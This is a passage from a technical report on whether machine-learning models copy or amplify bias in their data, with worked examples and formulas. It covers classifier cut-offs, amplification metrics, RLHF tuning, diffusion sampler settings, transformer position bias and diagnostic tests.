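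The bank's decisions agree with the records more often this way, in 60% of cases for each group. If it instead approved 60% of A and 40% of B at random, it would preserve the original gap, but only 52% of its decisions would agree with the records (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An image generator that always picks the likelier animal turns cats into dogs for the same reason.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give an even starker example, in which a company used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female ones. A perfect model with a cut-off of one half hires all the men and none of the women. To separate what the company inherited from what it added, they define the margin complement, which is the final decision (1 or 0) minus the score. Averaging over each group gives

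gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap in margin complements

In this example, 2 points of the 100-point gap come from the scores and 98 come from the cut-off. American employment law allows an employer to use some features that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should specify whether this defence covers only the difference already in the scores or also the part that the cut-off adds.

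Rounding matters less when the features are informative, because most scores are already close to 0 or 1. Rounding can also narrow a gap, as in the earlier example of the mislabelled group. In that example, half of each group is qualified, and the table gives the results of copying the records perfectly and applying a cut-off of 0.5.

| Qualified B members mislabelled | Their score | B's recorded rate | B's approval rate | Recorded gap | Gap in decisions | Amplification |
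|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0 | −20 points |
| 60% | 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 30 points | 50 points | +20 points |

The cut-off works like a majority vote among records with the same features, so it can remove data bias or exaggerate it, depending on whether most of those records are right. The sign of the amplification does not indicate whether the decisions are right. If the records in the first row had been accurate, the same −20 points would mean the bank was approving many people in group B who would default.

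### From cooking pictures to error rates

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured bias amplification in image recognition. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it, and kept 212 activities that people commonly do. For each activity, they compared men's share of the people doing it in the training labels with men's share in the model's predictions for new pictures. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training labels but 16% in the predictions, so the gap between women's and men's shares doubled from 34 percentage points to 68.

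Across all activities, the share of the gender already in the majority rose by an average of 0.050, and by 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. A second model, which recognised 66 kinds of object in the COCO collection of photographs, had an average amplification of 0.036. Amplification varied a lot between activities, and fewer than half showed any.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. In COCO, men appear in about 70% of the pictures of people but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The measure treats ovens as associated with men because 56% is more than half. When the model cut men's share of the oven pictures by 10 points, it strengthened the association with women, but the measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

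The measure can also give different scores to equally large changes. Suppose that 40 of the 50 people in group A have some outcome, and 10 of the 50 in group B. A model that misses all 10 in B raises A's share of the positive predictions from 80% to 100%, while a model that predicts the outcome for everyone in A raises it only to 83%. Both models widen the gap between the groups' rates by 20 percentage points.

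Third, the measure mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. The model could have been predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, or men too often in pictures of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked each possibility against the true labels. In pictures of men, the model predicted a keyboard 0.20% of the time instead of 0.32%, which is too seldom. In pictures of keyboards, it predicted a man 78% of the time instead of 70%, so the error was in recognising gender.

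They therefore proposed measuring the two directions separately. For the effect of group on outcome, they calculate for each group

P(model predicts the outcome | group) − P(recorded outcome | group)

They count a change as positive if it strengthens the association in the data and negative if it weakens it, then average over all groups and outcomes. With two groups and one outcome, the result is half the amplification defined at the start of this section. To measure the effect of outcome on group, they swap the two in the formula. To test the measures, they hid the people in COCO pictures behind masks. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people made the model more biased in general. On the new measures, the effect of gender on object recognition fell slightly below zero, while the effect of objects on gender recognition rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model, with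 no person visible, predicted gender from the objects.

The cut-off explained much of the original COCO result. The model had predicted a man in 75.6% of pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two figures matched, amplification on the older measure dropped from 0.040 to 0.001. A correction that Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification had only lowered it to 0.021. Matching the overall rate does not always help, however. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, the bank already approves 50% of all applicants, the same share as in the records, and the gap is still 100 points.

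The most recent of these measures comes from work on automated marking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied the marking of science answers by English learners and other students in California. They define amplification as the gap in the model's top marks minus the gap in the human markers' top marks, and show that it depends only on the model's errors:

amplification = (FP_A − FP_B) + (FN_B − FN_A)

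A stands for the other students and B for the English learners. FP is the share of a whole group that the model wrongly gives the top mark, and FN is the share that it wrongly denies the top mark. The false positive and false negative rates in the earlier table of measures divide by only part of the group. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, the bank wrongly approves 40% of group A and wrongly refuses 40% of group B, and these two shares add up to the 80 points.

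Wang and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions and tested it on many more. On every question, the model widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other students, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of the gap in the human marks. They blame the scarcity of top-scoring answers by English learners, which leads the model to associate good answers with the phrasing of other students. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners reduced the average amplification on four of the questions and increased it on the fifth. These changes were small compared with the variation between training runs, so they only weakly support the explanation, and a cut-off could produce the same pattern of errors.

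Zero amplification does not show that a model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky found almost none at nearly every cut-off in the reoffending scores that ProPublica had investigated, although the false positive rates of the two racial groups differed widely. The measured amplification also depends on the baseline. They had a version of BERT fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, and the same outputs gave an amplification of 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she" and −0.125 against the actual gender make-up of the American workforce.

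### What the learner adds

Measuring amplification in a model's probabilities, before it chooses a label, helps show how much comes from forced choices. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) did this for the imSitu activities in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*. Amplification was 0.097 in the model's top predictions and 0.032 in its probabilities. A model with the lowest possible log loss would have none in its probabilities, so the 0.032 must come from imperfect learning. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove it, amplification in the top predictions fell only to 0.067, and they attribute the remainder to the forced choice. They suspect that overfitting caused the amplification in the probabilities, which became more extreme as the model overfitted, but they did not test this directly.

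*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) similarly distinguishes amplification that no learner can avoid from amplification that comes from the training method. It defines bias as the average prediction minus the average label. This measures bias towards a class, such as "approve", and does not involve groups of people.

For the unavoidable part, they assume that each feature follows a bell curve within each class, with the same spread in both classes and no correlation between features. Let p be the share of positive cases, and let D be the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. The most accurate rule then predicts the positive class at a rate of

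1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is one half, the rule predicts positives at exactly the right rate. Otherwise it predicts the commoner class too often, and by more when the classes are harder to tell apart. Reducing this bias always costs accuracy.

Applying the formula to two groups separately turns a bias towards a class into a gap between groups. Suppose 75% of group A and 25% of group B are positive, and the model's inputs include each person's group.

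| Distance between the classes (D) | A's predicted rate | B's predicted rate | Gap (50 points in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 98 points |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 78 points |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 57 points |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

The best model behaves almost as if group were its only input when the features are weak, but it hardly amplifies the bias when they are strong. Leino and colleagues found the same tendency in real data. In a dataset on drug use with fairly weak features (D = 0.86), 78% of people belonged to the more common class, and a naive Bayes classifier overpredicted that class by 12 percentage points.

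One experiment isolated the exaggeration that comes from training by using generated data in which half the cases were positive, so the unavoidable part was zero. Each class had one reliable feature, and up to a thousand noisy features all leaned slightly towards the positive class. The best rule gives the noisy features very little weight. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent gave them too much, and because they all leaned the same way, their effects added up. With a thousand noisy features, the model overpredicted the positive class by 24 percentage points. The error shrank as the number of training examples grew.

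The choice of optimiser mattered more than the type of model. Support vector classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent showed the same bias as logistic regression, but those trained by another standard method showed little. Training logistic regression with L-BFGS instead produced a weaker bias, and in fewer datasets.

This part of the bias can be removed without losing accuracy. In a medical dataset called prostate, 51% of the cases belonged to the more common class, but the model predicted that class about 98% of the time and was right in only 53% of cases. Leino and colleagues then kept only the most influential features. The gap between the predicted and actual shares fell from 47 percentage points to 10, and accuracy rose to 90%. Such an error harms one group more than another only if it changes more of that group's decisions, and they did not measure whether it did.

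### Model size, training time and amount of data

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied one factor at a time in an artificial image task. They randomly divided the categories of an image collection into a positive and a negative class, then created two groups by inverting the colours of some pictures. They controlled how strongly group was associated with class by inverting more of the negative pictures than the positive ones. They used Wang and Russakovsky's measure of the effect of group on outcome.

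When group and class were unrelated in the data, there was no amplification. Amplification generally grew as the association got stronger, until the association was nearly perfect and there was little room left to exaggerate it.

On CIFAR-100, amplification fell and then rose as capacity increased from the smallest or most heavily regularised networks to the largest or least regularised. Hall and colleagues suggest that a network with little capacity relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was the inverted colours. One with a lot of capacity can learn both the object and the colours, and uses the colours to make its predictions more confident. The initial fall agrees with Cunningham and Delany's finding that strong regularisation increases underestimation. The penalty on large weights that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer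 who tunes for accuracy alone may accept more amplification than necessary.

The amount of training data also had a non-linear effect. Above a certain size, more data reduced amplification, as in the experiments by Leino and colleagues. But very small training sets produced little amplification, probably because the network overfitted and never learned the association between group and class.

Amplification was highest at the start of training. The network soon did well on pictures whose class was the usual one for their group, but learned the exceptions much more slowly. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the class was whether the colours were inverted and the group was the object, the network instead narrowed the gap early in training. They concluded that amplification occurs mainly when group is easier to recognise than class.

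To test this, they blended two photographs into each picture, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks weakened the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph dominated. Part of this result could occur even with a faultless learner. If only the group photograph is visible, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other are positive, the most accurate rule is to label everyone in the first group positive and everyone in the second negative, which widens the gap from 60 percentage points to 100. The measure uses final decisions, so it cannot separate this effect from amplification caused by the learner. The early peak in amplification is better evidence that the learner contributes, because the same network later amplified the bias much less on the same data with the same cut-off.

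All of these experiments sorted images into two classes and used two artificial groups. Hall and colleagues recommend tuning a model's size, regularisation and training time to reduce amplification, but this requires knowing which groups people belong to.

### One model for everyone or one for each group

Bell and Sagun's amplification factor, by contrast, divides the accuracy gap under joint training by the gap under separate training. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the same ratio with squared error in place of accuracy. Their theory predicts this ratio for ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features with a penalty on the squared weights. To imitate neural networks of different sizes, they combine the original features at random into m new ones and fit a weight to each. The theory is exact in the limit where the number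 of examples n, the number of original features and m all grow in proportion. Each group can have its own spread of features, true weights and amount of label noise.

The theory predicts that pooling the groups in one model can amplify the gap even if the groups are equal in size and no feature is misleading, as Bell and Sagun had found with photographs. In one set of calculations, with three-quarters as many original features as examples, models with more weights than examples (m > n) generally amplified the gap, and those with fewer generally reduced it. Weakening the penalty or training for longer strengthened both effects. With a heavy penalty or very short training, the ratio was close to 1.

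This seems to contradict Hall and colleagues, who found that amplification was greatest early in training and high under heavy regularisation. The two studies measured different things, but that cannot fully explain the apparent contradiction, because Bell and Sagun used nearly the same ratio as the theory and also found an early peak. The theory describes a linear model, and Subramonian and colleagues warn that some mechanisms may differ in non-linear networks.

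They also tested a case where pooling data from two groups helps. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave false training labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A single network trained on both had similar error rates for the two colours, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to green digits.

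The definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The table applies three of them to examples from this report. The groups are the same size in every row except the last, and an error is a prediction that differs from the recorded label. The last row is the logistic regression that got every member of a minority wrong because their pattern was the reverse of the majority's.

| Example | Change in the gap between positive rates | Change in the overall positive rate | Error gap, separate models → pooled model |
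|---|---|---|---|
| Group is the only feature, rates of 60% and 40% | +80 points | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 60% of qualified B members mislabelled | +20 points | −10 points | 20 → 20 points |
| 40% of qualified B members mislabelled | −20 points | +10 points | 20 → 20 points |
| Minority with the reverse pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 → 100 points |

In the first row, the bank refuses an entire group, and separate models would make the same decisions. Comparing error rates doesn't reveal this problem because the bank makes the same proportion of errors in both groups. In the last row, false approvals and false refusals cancel out within the minority. Half of each group is positive in both the data and the predictions, so comparing positive rates doesn't reveal the errors. Leino and colleagues' measure, the change in the overall positive rate, misses both problems.

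This also explains why Hall and colleagues found no amplification in data where group and class were unrelated, while Bell and Sagun found some in such data. A measure that scores changes to an existing association as positive or negative has no clear direction when there is no association. *DPA* (2024) criticises earlier directional measures for this, since none of them could register both increases and decreases in bias on a balanced dataset. The simple difference in positive rates still works on balanced data if the analyst decides in advance which group's rate to subtract from the other's.

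## Do language models and image generators copy bias or add it?

Language models and image generators produce text and pictures, so they have no recorded label to get right for each person. Their outputs can still favour a group, an opinion or a stereotype more than their data do. Developers build these systems in stages, and each stage can preserve or exaggerate the frequencies in its input.

### Pretraining and decoding

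In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. Training usually minimizes log loss, so the ideal model copies the frequencies in its corpus. If 60% of the sentences that begin "The doctor said that" continue with "he" and 40% with "she", the ideal model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" a probability of 0.4. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) notes that researchers had found human implicit biases in large bodies of text years before companies released language models trained on such text.

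The model then has to turn its probabilities into words, a step called decoding. Most systems draw the next token at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

chance of choosing option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model calls the doctor "he" 60% of the time. At 0.5 the split becomes 69/31, and at 0.1 it becomes 98/2. At zero, the system always chooses the most likely token, so the split is 100/0, as when a classifier applies a cut-off. The model has learned the same thing in every case. The difference is visible only across many outputs, such as a thousand stories about doctors.

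### Preference tuning with an exact reward

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer y a score r(y). The scores predict the raters' choices by the formula

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

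If 60% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 1's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that only maximised expected reward would give answer 1 every time.

Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability after tuning. The quantity to maximise is

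Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here summed over all possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β D(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. For two answers, it comes down to

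final odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The table gives the tuned model's probability for the answer that 60% of raters prefer.

| β | Starting model gives it 10% | Starting model gives it 50% | Starting model gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

If the starting model favors neither option, β sharpens or flattens the raters' preferences in the same way that temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. At β = 1 the tuned model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split, and at β = 0.1 it gives about 98/2. A large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged.

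Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the tuned model generally matches the raters' preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every response equal probability, which real starting models do not. Other combinations can match a particular split by chance. They call the mismatch an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Early stopping reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the optimum does not match the raters' preferences. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with related measures does not help either.

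The bias in the first column of the table is only partly algorithmic. At β = 1, the answer that most raters prefer appears 14% of the time because the starting model rarely gave it, a tendency that model learned from its own training data. The penalty lets a bias in the older data override the newer data.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually ignores a minority's preference. In their analysis, this happens when the starting model's probability is close to 0 or 1. A majority's preference can also be nearly ignored. With β = 1, the probability of an answer that 60% of raters prefer rises only from 1% to 1.5%.

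To see how common such extremes are, they generated pairs of answers with the language model Llama-2-7B. The starting model's relative probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more spread out. They suspect answer length is the cause, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If so, the extremes are weak evidence about opinions, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways, short and long, and its share of the output is the sum over all of them. Better evidence comes from an earlier study they cite, in which Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

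Their proposed correction replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. The model maximises

Σ π(y) (r(y) − log π(y))

The same algebra shows that the optimum is exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), which is the raters' own split and no longer includes the starting model. But the starting model also kept the text readable. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model may score nonsense well because it was not trained on any. When Xiao and colleagues tuned a small model, OPT-1.3B, with the pure correction, its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) rose to about 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard tuning.

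They therefore applied the bonus only to answers that the starting model considers reasonably likely, and kept the old penalty for the rest. The divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which is still far from a match. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long, and their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Matching preferences between pairs of answers evidently doesn't ensure varied text. A 60/40 split among raters is worth preserving when the question is which dish to add to a menu, but not always when the question has a correct answer and some of the raters are wrong.

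### Raters who prefer typical text

The derivation so far takes the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences themselves are a cause of lost variety, because people like familiar text. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y)

The starting model's log probability stands in for how typical an answer is, and α measures how much raters favour typical answers of the same quality. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* gives

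π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y / β)

For equally good answers, such as two equally funny jokes, the last factor is the same, so only the exponent can change the split between them. If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and tuning does not change the starting model's split. If α is 0.5 and the starting model produces the two jokes 60% and 40% of the time, the split becomes 65/35 with β = 1 and 92/8 with β = 0.1.

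To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which of two pretrained models measured typicality. These values cannot be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for typical text may be a preference for clearer writing.

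Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as more fundamental than the algorithmic one, since it would apply even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. But in their formula, the effect depends on both the raters and the algorithm. The raters' bias enters only as α/β, so a strong penalty (large β) can make it negligible and a weak one can make it severe. When answers differ in quality, a small β exaggerates the difference whether or not raters prefer typical answers. Between equally good answers, though, there is no difference to exaggerate unless raters prefer the more typical one.

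Preference tuning does not seem to erase what the model learned about the alternatives. Asking for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, raised the variety of creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its former level. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option was ahead by over 14 in log odds, which is more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would halve a lead of 14 to 7, leaving odds of about 1,100 to one.

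### Which training stage do the biases come from?

The evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces variety in a model's output. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, reduced it. After preference optimisation, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test set each drew answers that all meant the same thing. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which some model families lost the most variety during fine-tuning on examples and others during preference optimisation. It also finds that the loss is not inevitable, and that some models produce more variety than the data they should imitate.

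Sometimes the cause is clearly in the fine-tuning data. Language models often write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, and Hamilton and Mimno traced this tendency in one open model to 3,053 stories among its post-training examples. Because that model was copying its data, changing β would not have been the obvious remedy.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) makes a more direct comparison for biases in judgement, using two open models, T5 and OLMo, that differ in both their pretraining and instruction data. It fine-tunes each pretrained model on each set of instructions to test whether a bias follows the pretrained model or the instructions. It concludes that the biases originate in pretraining, though fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken them. All three biases that the paper compares in detail grew in T5 after instruction tuning. In OLMo, one grew and two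 shrank, including the certainty effect, which is an excessive preference for a sure outcome over a risky one.

A bias that arises in pretraining could come from the data or the learner, because pretraining involves both. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that language models do more than mirror their data. Their best example is an experiment in which models selecting candidates came to prefer some invented social groups over others. Because the groups were invented and the experiment controlled for the candidates' quality, neither an inherited stereotype nor a real difference could explain the preferences.

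They also argue that preference tuning teaches models to give unbiased answers without removing their biased associations. In one study they cite, researchers gave several models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs more often and were more likely to sentence them to death, although they described African Americans positively when asked directly. These results limit what one can conclude from tests that change only a name, because a name is a fairly obvious cue.

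Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that many biases are growing with each generation of models. But in hiring, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. Their study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of matched applications each. In a large field experiment with the same design, human employers had favoured white applicants by 1.6 percentage points. If models only copied the prejudices in old text, a reversal would be hard to explain. Changes in the training after pretraining are a likely reason, though the pretraining data also change between generations. To separate these explanations, researchers need the versions of a model saved after each training stage, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to provide.

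### Sampler settings in image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. A neural network estimates the noise to remove, and a separate program, the sampler, controls the number of steps, how closely the picture follows the user's request and whether fresh noise is added along the way.

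Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, left trained networks unchanged and varied only the sampler. One network had learned from pictures of handwritten digits, 90% of which had the background colour assigned to their digit. With few sampling steps, fewer than 90% of the digits it generated appeared on their assigned colour, and with many steps, more than 90% did. The same network thus reduced or amplified the bias depending on the number of steps, which users normally choose for speed.

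They then asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. Men made up between 94.9% and 98.7% of the lawyers, and their share tended to rise with the number of steps. At the low end of that range, about one lawyer in 20 was a woman, and at the high end, about one in 77. The quality score levelled off early, while men's share was still rising, so a user who stopped there would lose little quality and get somewhat more women.

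The guidance scale, w, had a clearer effect. It tells the sampler how far to exaggerate the difference between a picture of the requested thing and a picture of anything at all. As an approximation, guidance draws pictures in proportion to

p(picture | request)^(1 + w) / p(picture)^w

Suppose two digits are equally common, and each has its own background colour in 90% of its images and the other digit's colour in the rest. The two colours are then equally common, so the denominator doesn't affect the split. With w = 0 the generator copies the 90/10 split, and with w = 1 the ratio becomes 0.81 to 0.01, or about 99/1. In the experiments, higher guidance increased the bias, and low enough guidance with few steps reduced it below the level in the data.

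Why the number of steps matters is less clear. Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler taking few steps makes numerical errors early on, which divert some pictures from the usual path towards rarer ones. Yet on the coloured digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler also added fresh noise, whereas with Stable Diffusion it mattered even without fresh noise. For the noise, they propose a different mechanism, in which a random jump is more likely to land on a path to a typical picture because most paths lead to one. No one has tested either explanation directly.

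A network's design can also add bias. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained generators of different depths on CelebA and generated 10,000 faces without prompts. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the people are women.

| Encoding blocks in the network | Women among generated faces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 2, with wider blocks | 59.2% |
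| 3 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

The shallowest networks nearly copied the bias in the data, and the deepest added 13 percentage points to it. The wider two-block network was included to test whether the number of weights was responsible. In a parallel experiment with handwritten digits, a wider two-block network had about as many weights as the six-block one but did not amplify the bias, so amplification seems to depend on depth.

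Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing a generator to a vote among neighbouring training examples. Deeper networks form more abstract representations, which merge more examples together, and a merged group tends to resemble its majority. If the majority among three faces drawn at random from CelebA decided the gender of the next picture, it would show a woman 62% of the time. With nine faces, it would do so 70% of the time. This analogy makes the trend plausible but does not describe what the network computes. The sampler alone can also change the proportions, so the percentages apply only to the settings used in the experiment.

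Many claims that image generators amplify bias lack a proper baseline. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a study by Bianchi and colleagues as evidence of amplification, but Roos and colleagues note that it compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with real-world statistics. A generator's pictures can be more stereotyped than the world because its training pictures were. Comparing them with the training pictures can also mislead. Seshadri and colleagues found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification came from comparing short, gender-neutral requests with the detailed captions used in training. Some amplification remained after they accounted for this difference.

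### Position bias and the order of candidates

Language models can also favour an item because of where it appears in the prompt. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically and surnames from one group tend to come late in the alphabet, a preference for early positions disadvantages that group, even if the model has learned no associations with the names.

The architecture partly explains this. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer updates every token's representation with a weighted average of token representations, a process called attention. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model has to predict text it has not yet seen. The first token is therefore available to all the others, while the last is available only to itself.

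The advantage compounds from layer to layer. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token contributes a third of the third token's representation after one layer. In the second layer, the third token averages three representations in which the first token's shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the first token's share of the result rises to 61%. After three layers it is 79%.

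Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that under fairly general conditions this share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. Most transformers also encode positions in a way that favours nearby tokens, which counteracts this effect. For one such encoding, with strength m, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. With m = 0.5, that is about 18 positions after 12 layers and 37 after 24, so adding layers still shifts influence towards the beginning of the text.

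They then trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. In one experiment the match was equally likely to be in any position, so the data had no positional bias. The networks still did better when the match came early, and this advantage grew with depth, so the bias came from the learner alone. In another experiment the match was always first or last, and networks with positional encodings did worst on items in the middle. Large language models are known to have the same weakness, but it did not appear in the small networks when the data had no positional bias.

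In later theory, the architecture accounts for more of that weakness. Real transformers have residual connections, which add each token's existing representation to the output of every layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows that with these connections the first token does not necessarily dominate, and that the architecture alone often favours both ends of the text. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions of each token's influence had about 85% less error than those of a theory that included only attention.

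Hiring tests show that the order of résumés can change which one a model picks, but not always in the direction the causal mask would suggest. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with versions that differed only in certain qualifications, and gave them to four recent open models. All four picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. They could also declare a tie, so they did not necessarily choose the weaker one the rest of the time. When the models chose among four résumés in every possible order, the strongest did best in last place and worse the nearer it was to the top.

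Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite preference, with models favouring whoever came first. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The effect of order was as large as any demographic effect in the study, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Roy and colleagues also found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. In both studies, an arbitrary detail of presentation mattered at least as much as the applicant's apparent identity.

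The two results also show that the causal mask cannot be the whole explanation, since all these models presumably have one. Fine-tuning, the wording of the request and the length of the documents may each affect the direction of the bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion weights and in languages other than English, while models that reason at length before answering showed almost none. Size alone does not prevent the bias, since GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion weights, was among the four models that favoured the second résumé.

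## How can one tell whether the data or the learner is responsible?

A developer who finds a gap between groups in a model's outputs can look for its source by changing one thing at a time. Four useful tests need only the model and its records. They can show what the learner added, but finding out whether the records were already biased requires checking them against outside evidence.

### Four tests on the recorded data

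The developer first compares the model's approval rate for each group with the rate in held-out records. If the rates match, the learner has copied the recorded gap. In the bank example, the records showed a gap of 20 points between men and women, and the model widened it to 30, so the extra 10 points came from training or the cut-off. Comparing each group's average score with its approval rate in the records helps to show which. If they match, the cut-off widened the gap; if they don't, training did. The developer should also check error rates, because false approvals and false refusals can cancel out within a group, leaving an approval rate that matches the records despite the errors.

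Next, the developer trains different learners on the same rows, with the same features and cut-off. Any consistent difference between the results must come from the learner. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights of a network, so the developer trains each learner several times. An accurate learner may widen the gap by copying unequal records more exactly, so a wider gap does not always mean a worse learner. If no learner changes the gap, the data are the more likely source, but only if the learners differ in the assumption that could be causing it. For example, ten linear models without an interaction term would all predict poorly for a minority whose pattern is the reverse of the majority's.

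The developer then keeps the learner fixed and changes the data, for example by varying a group's share while holding the number of rows constant. When Jalal and colleagues did this with pictures of cats and dogs, PULSE made most of its errors on whichever animal was rarer in the training data. If a gap persists when the groups are equal in number, one group's pattern may be harder to learn, its features may be less informative, or its labels may be wrong. The developer can measure how strongly a learner passes on label errors by deliberately corrupting some labels, as Ceccon and colleagues did.

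Plotting each group's error against the number of training examples shows how much of the gap comes from a shortage of data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fitted curves of the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

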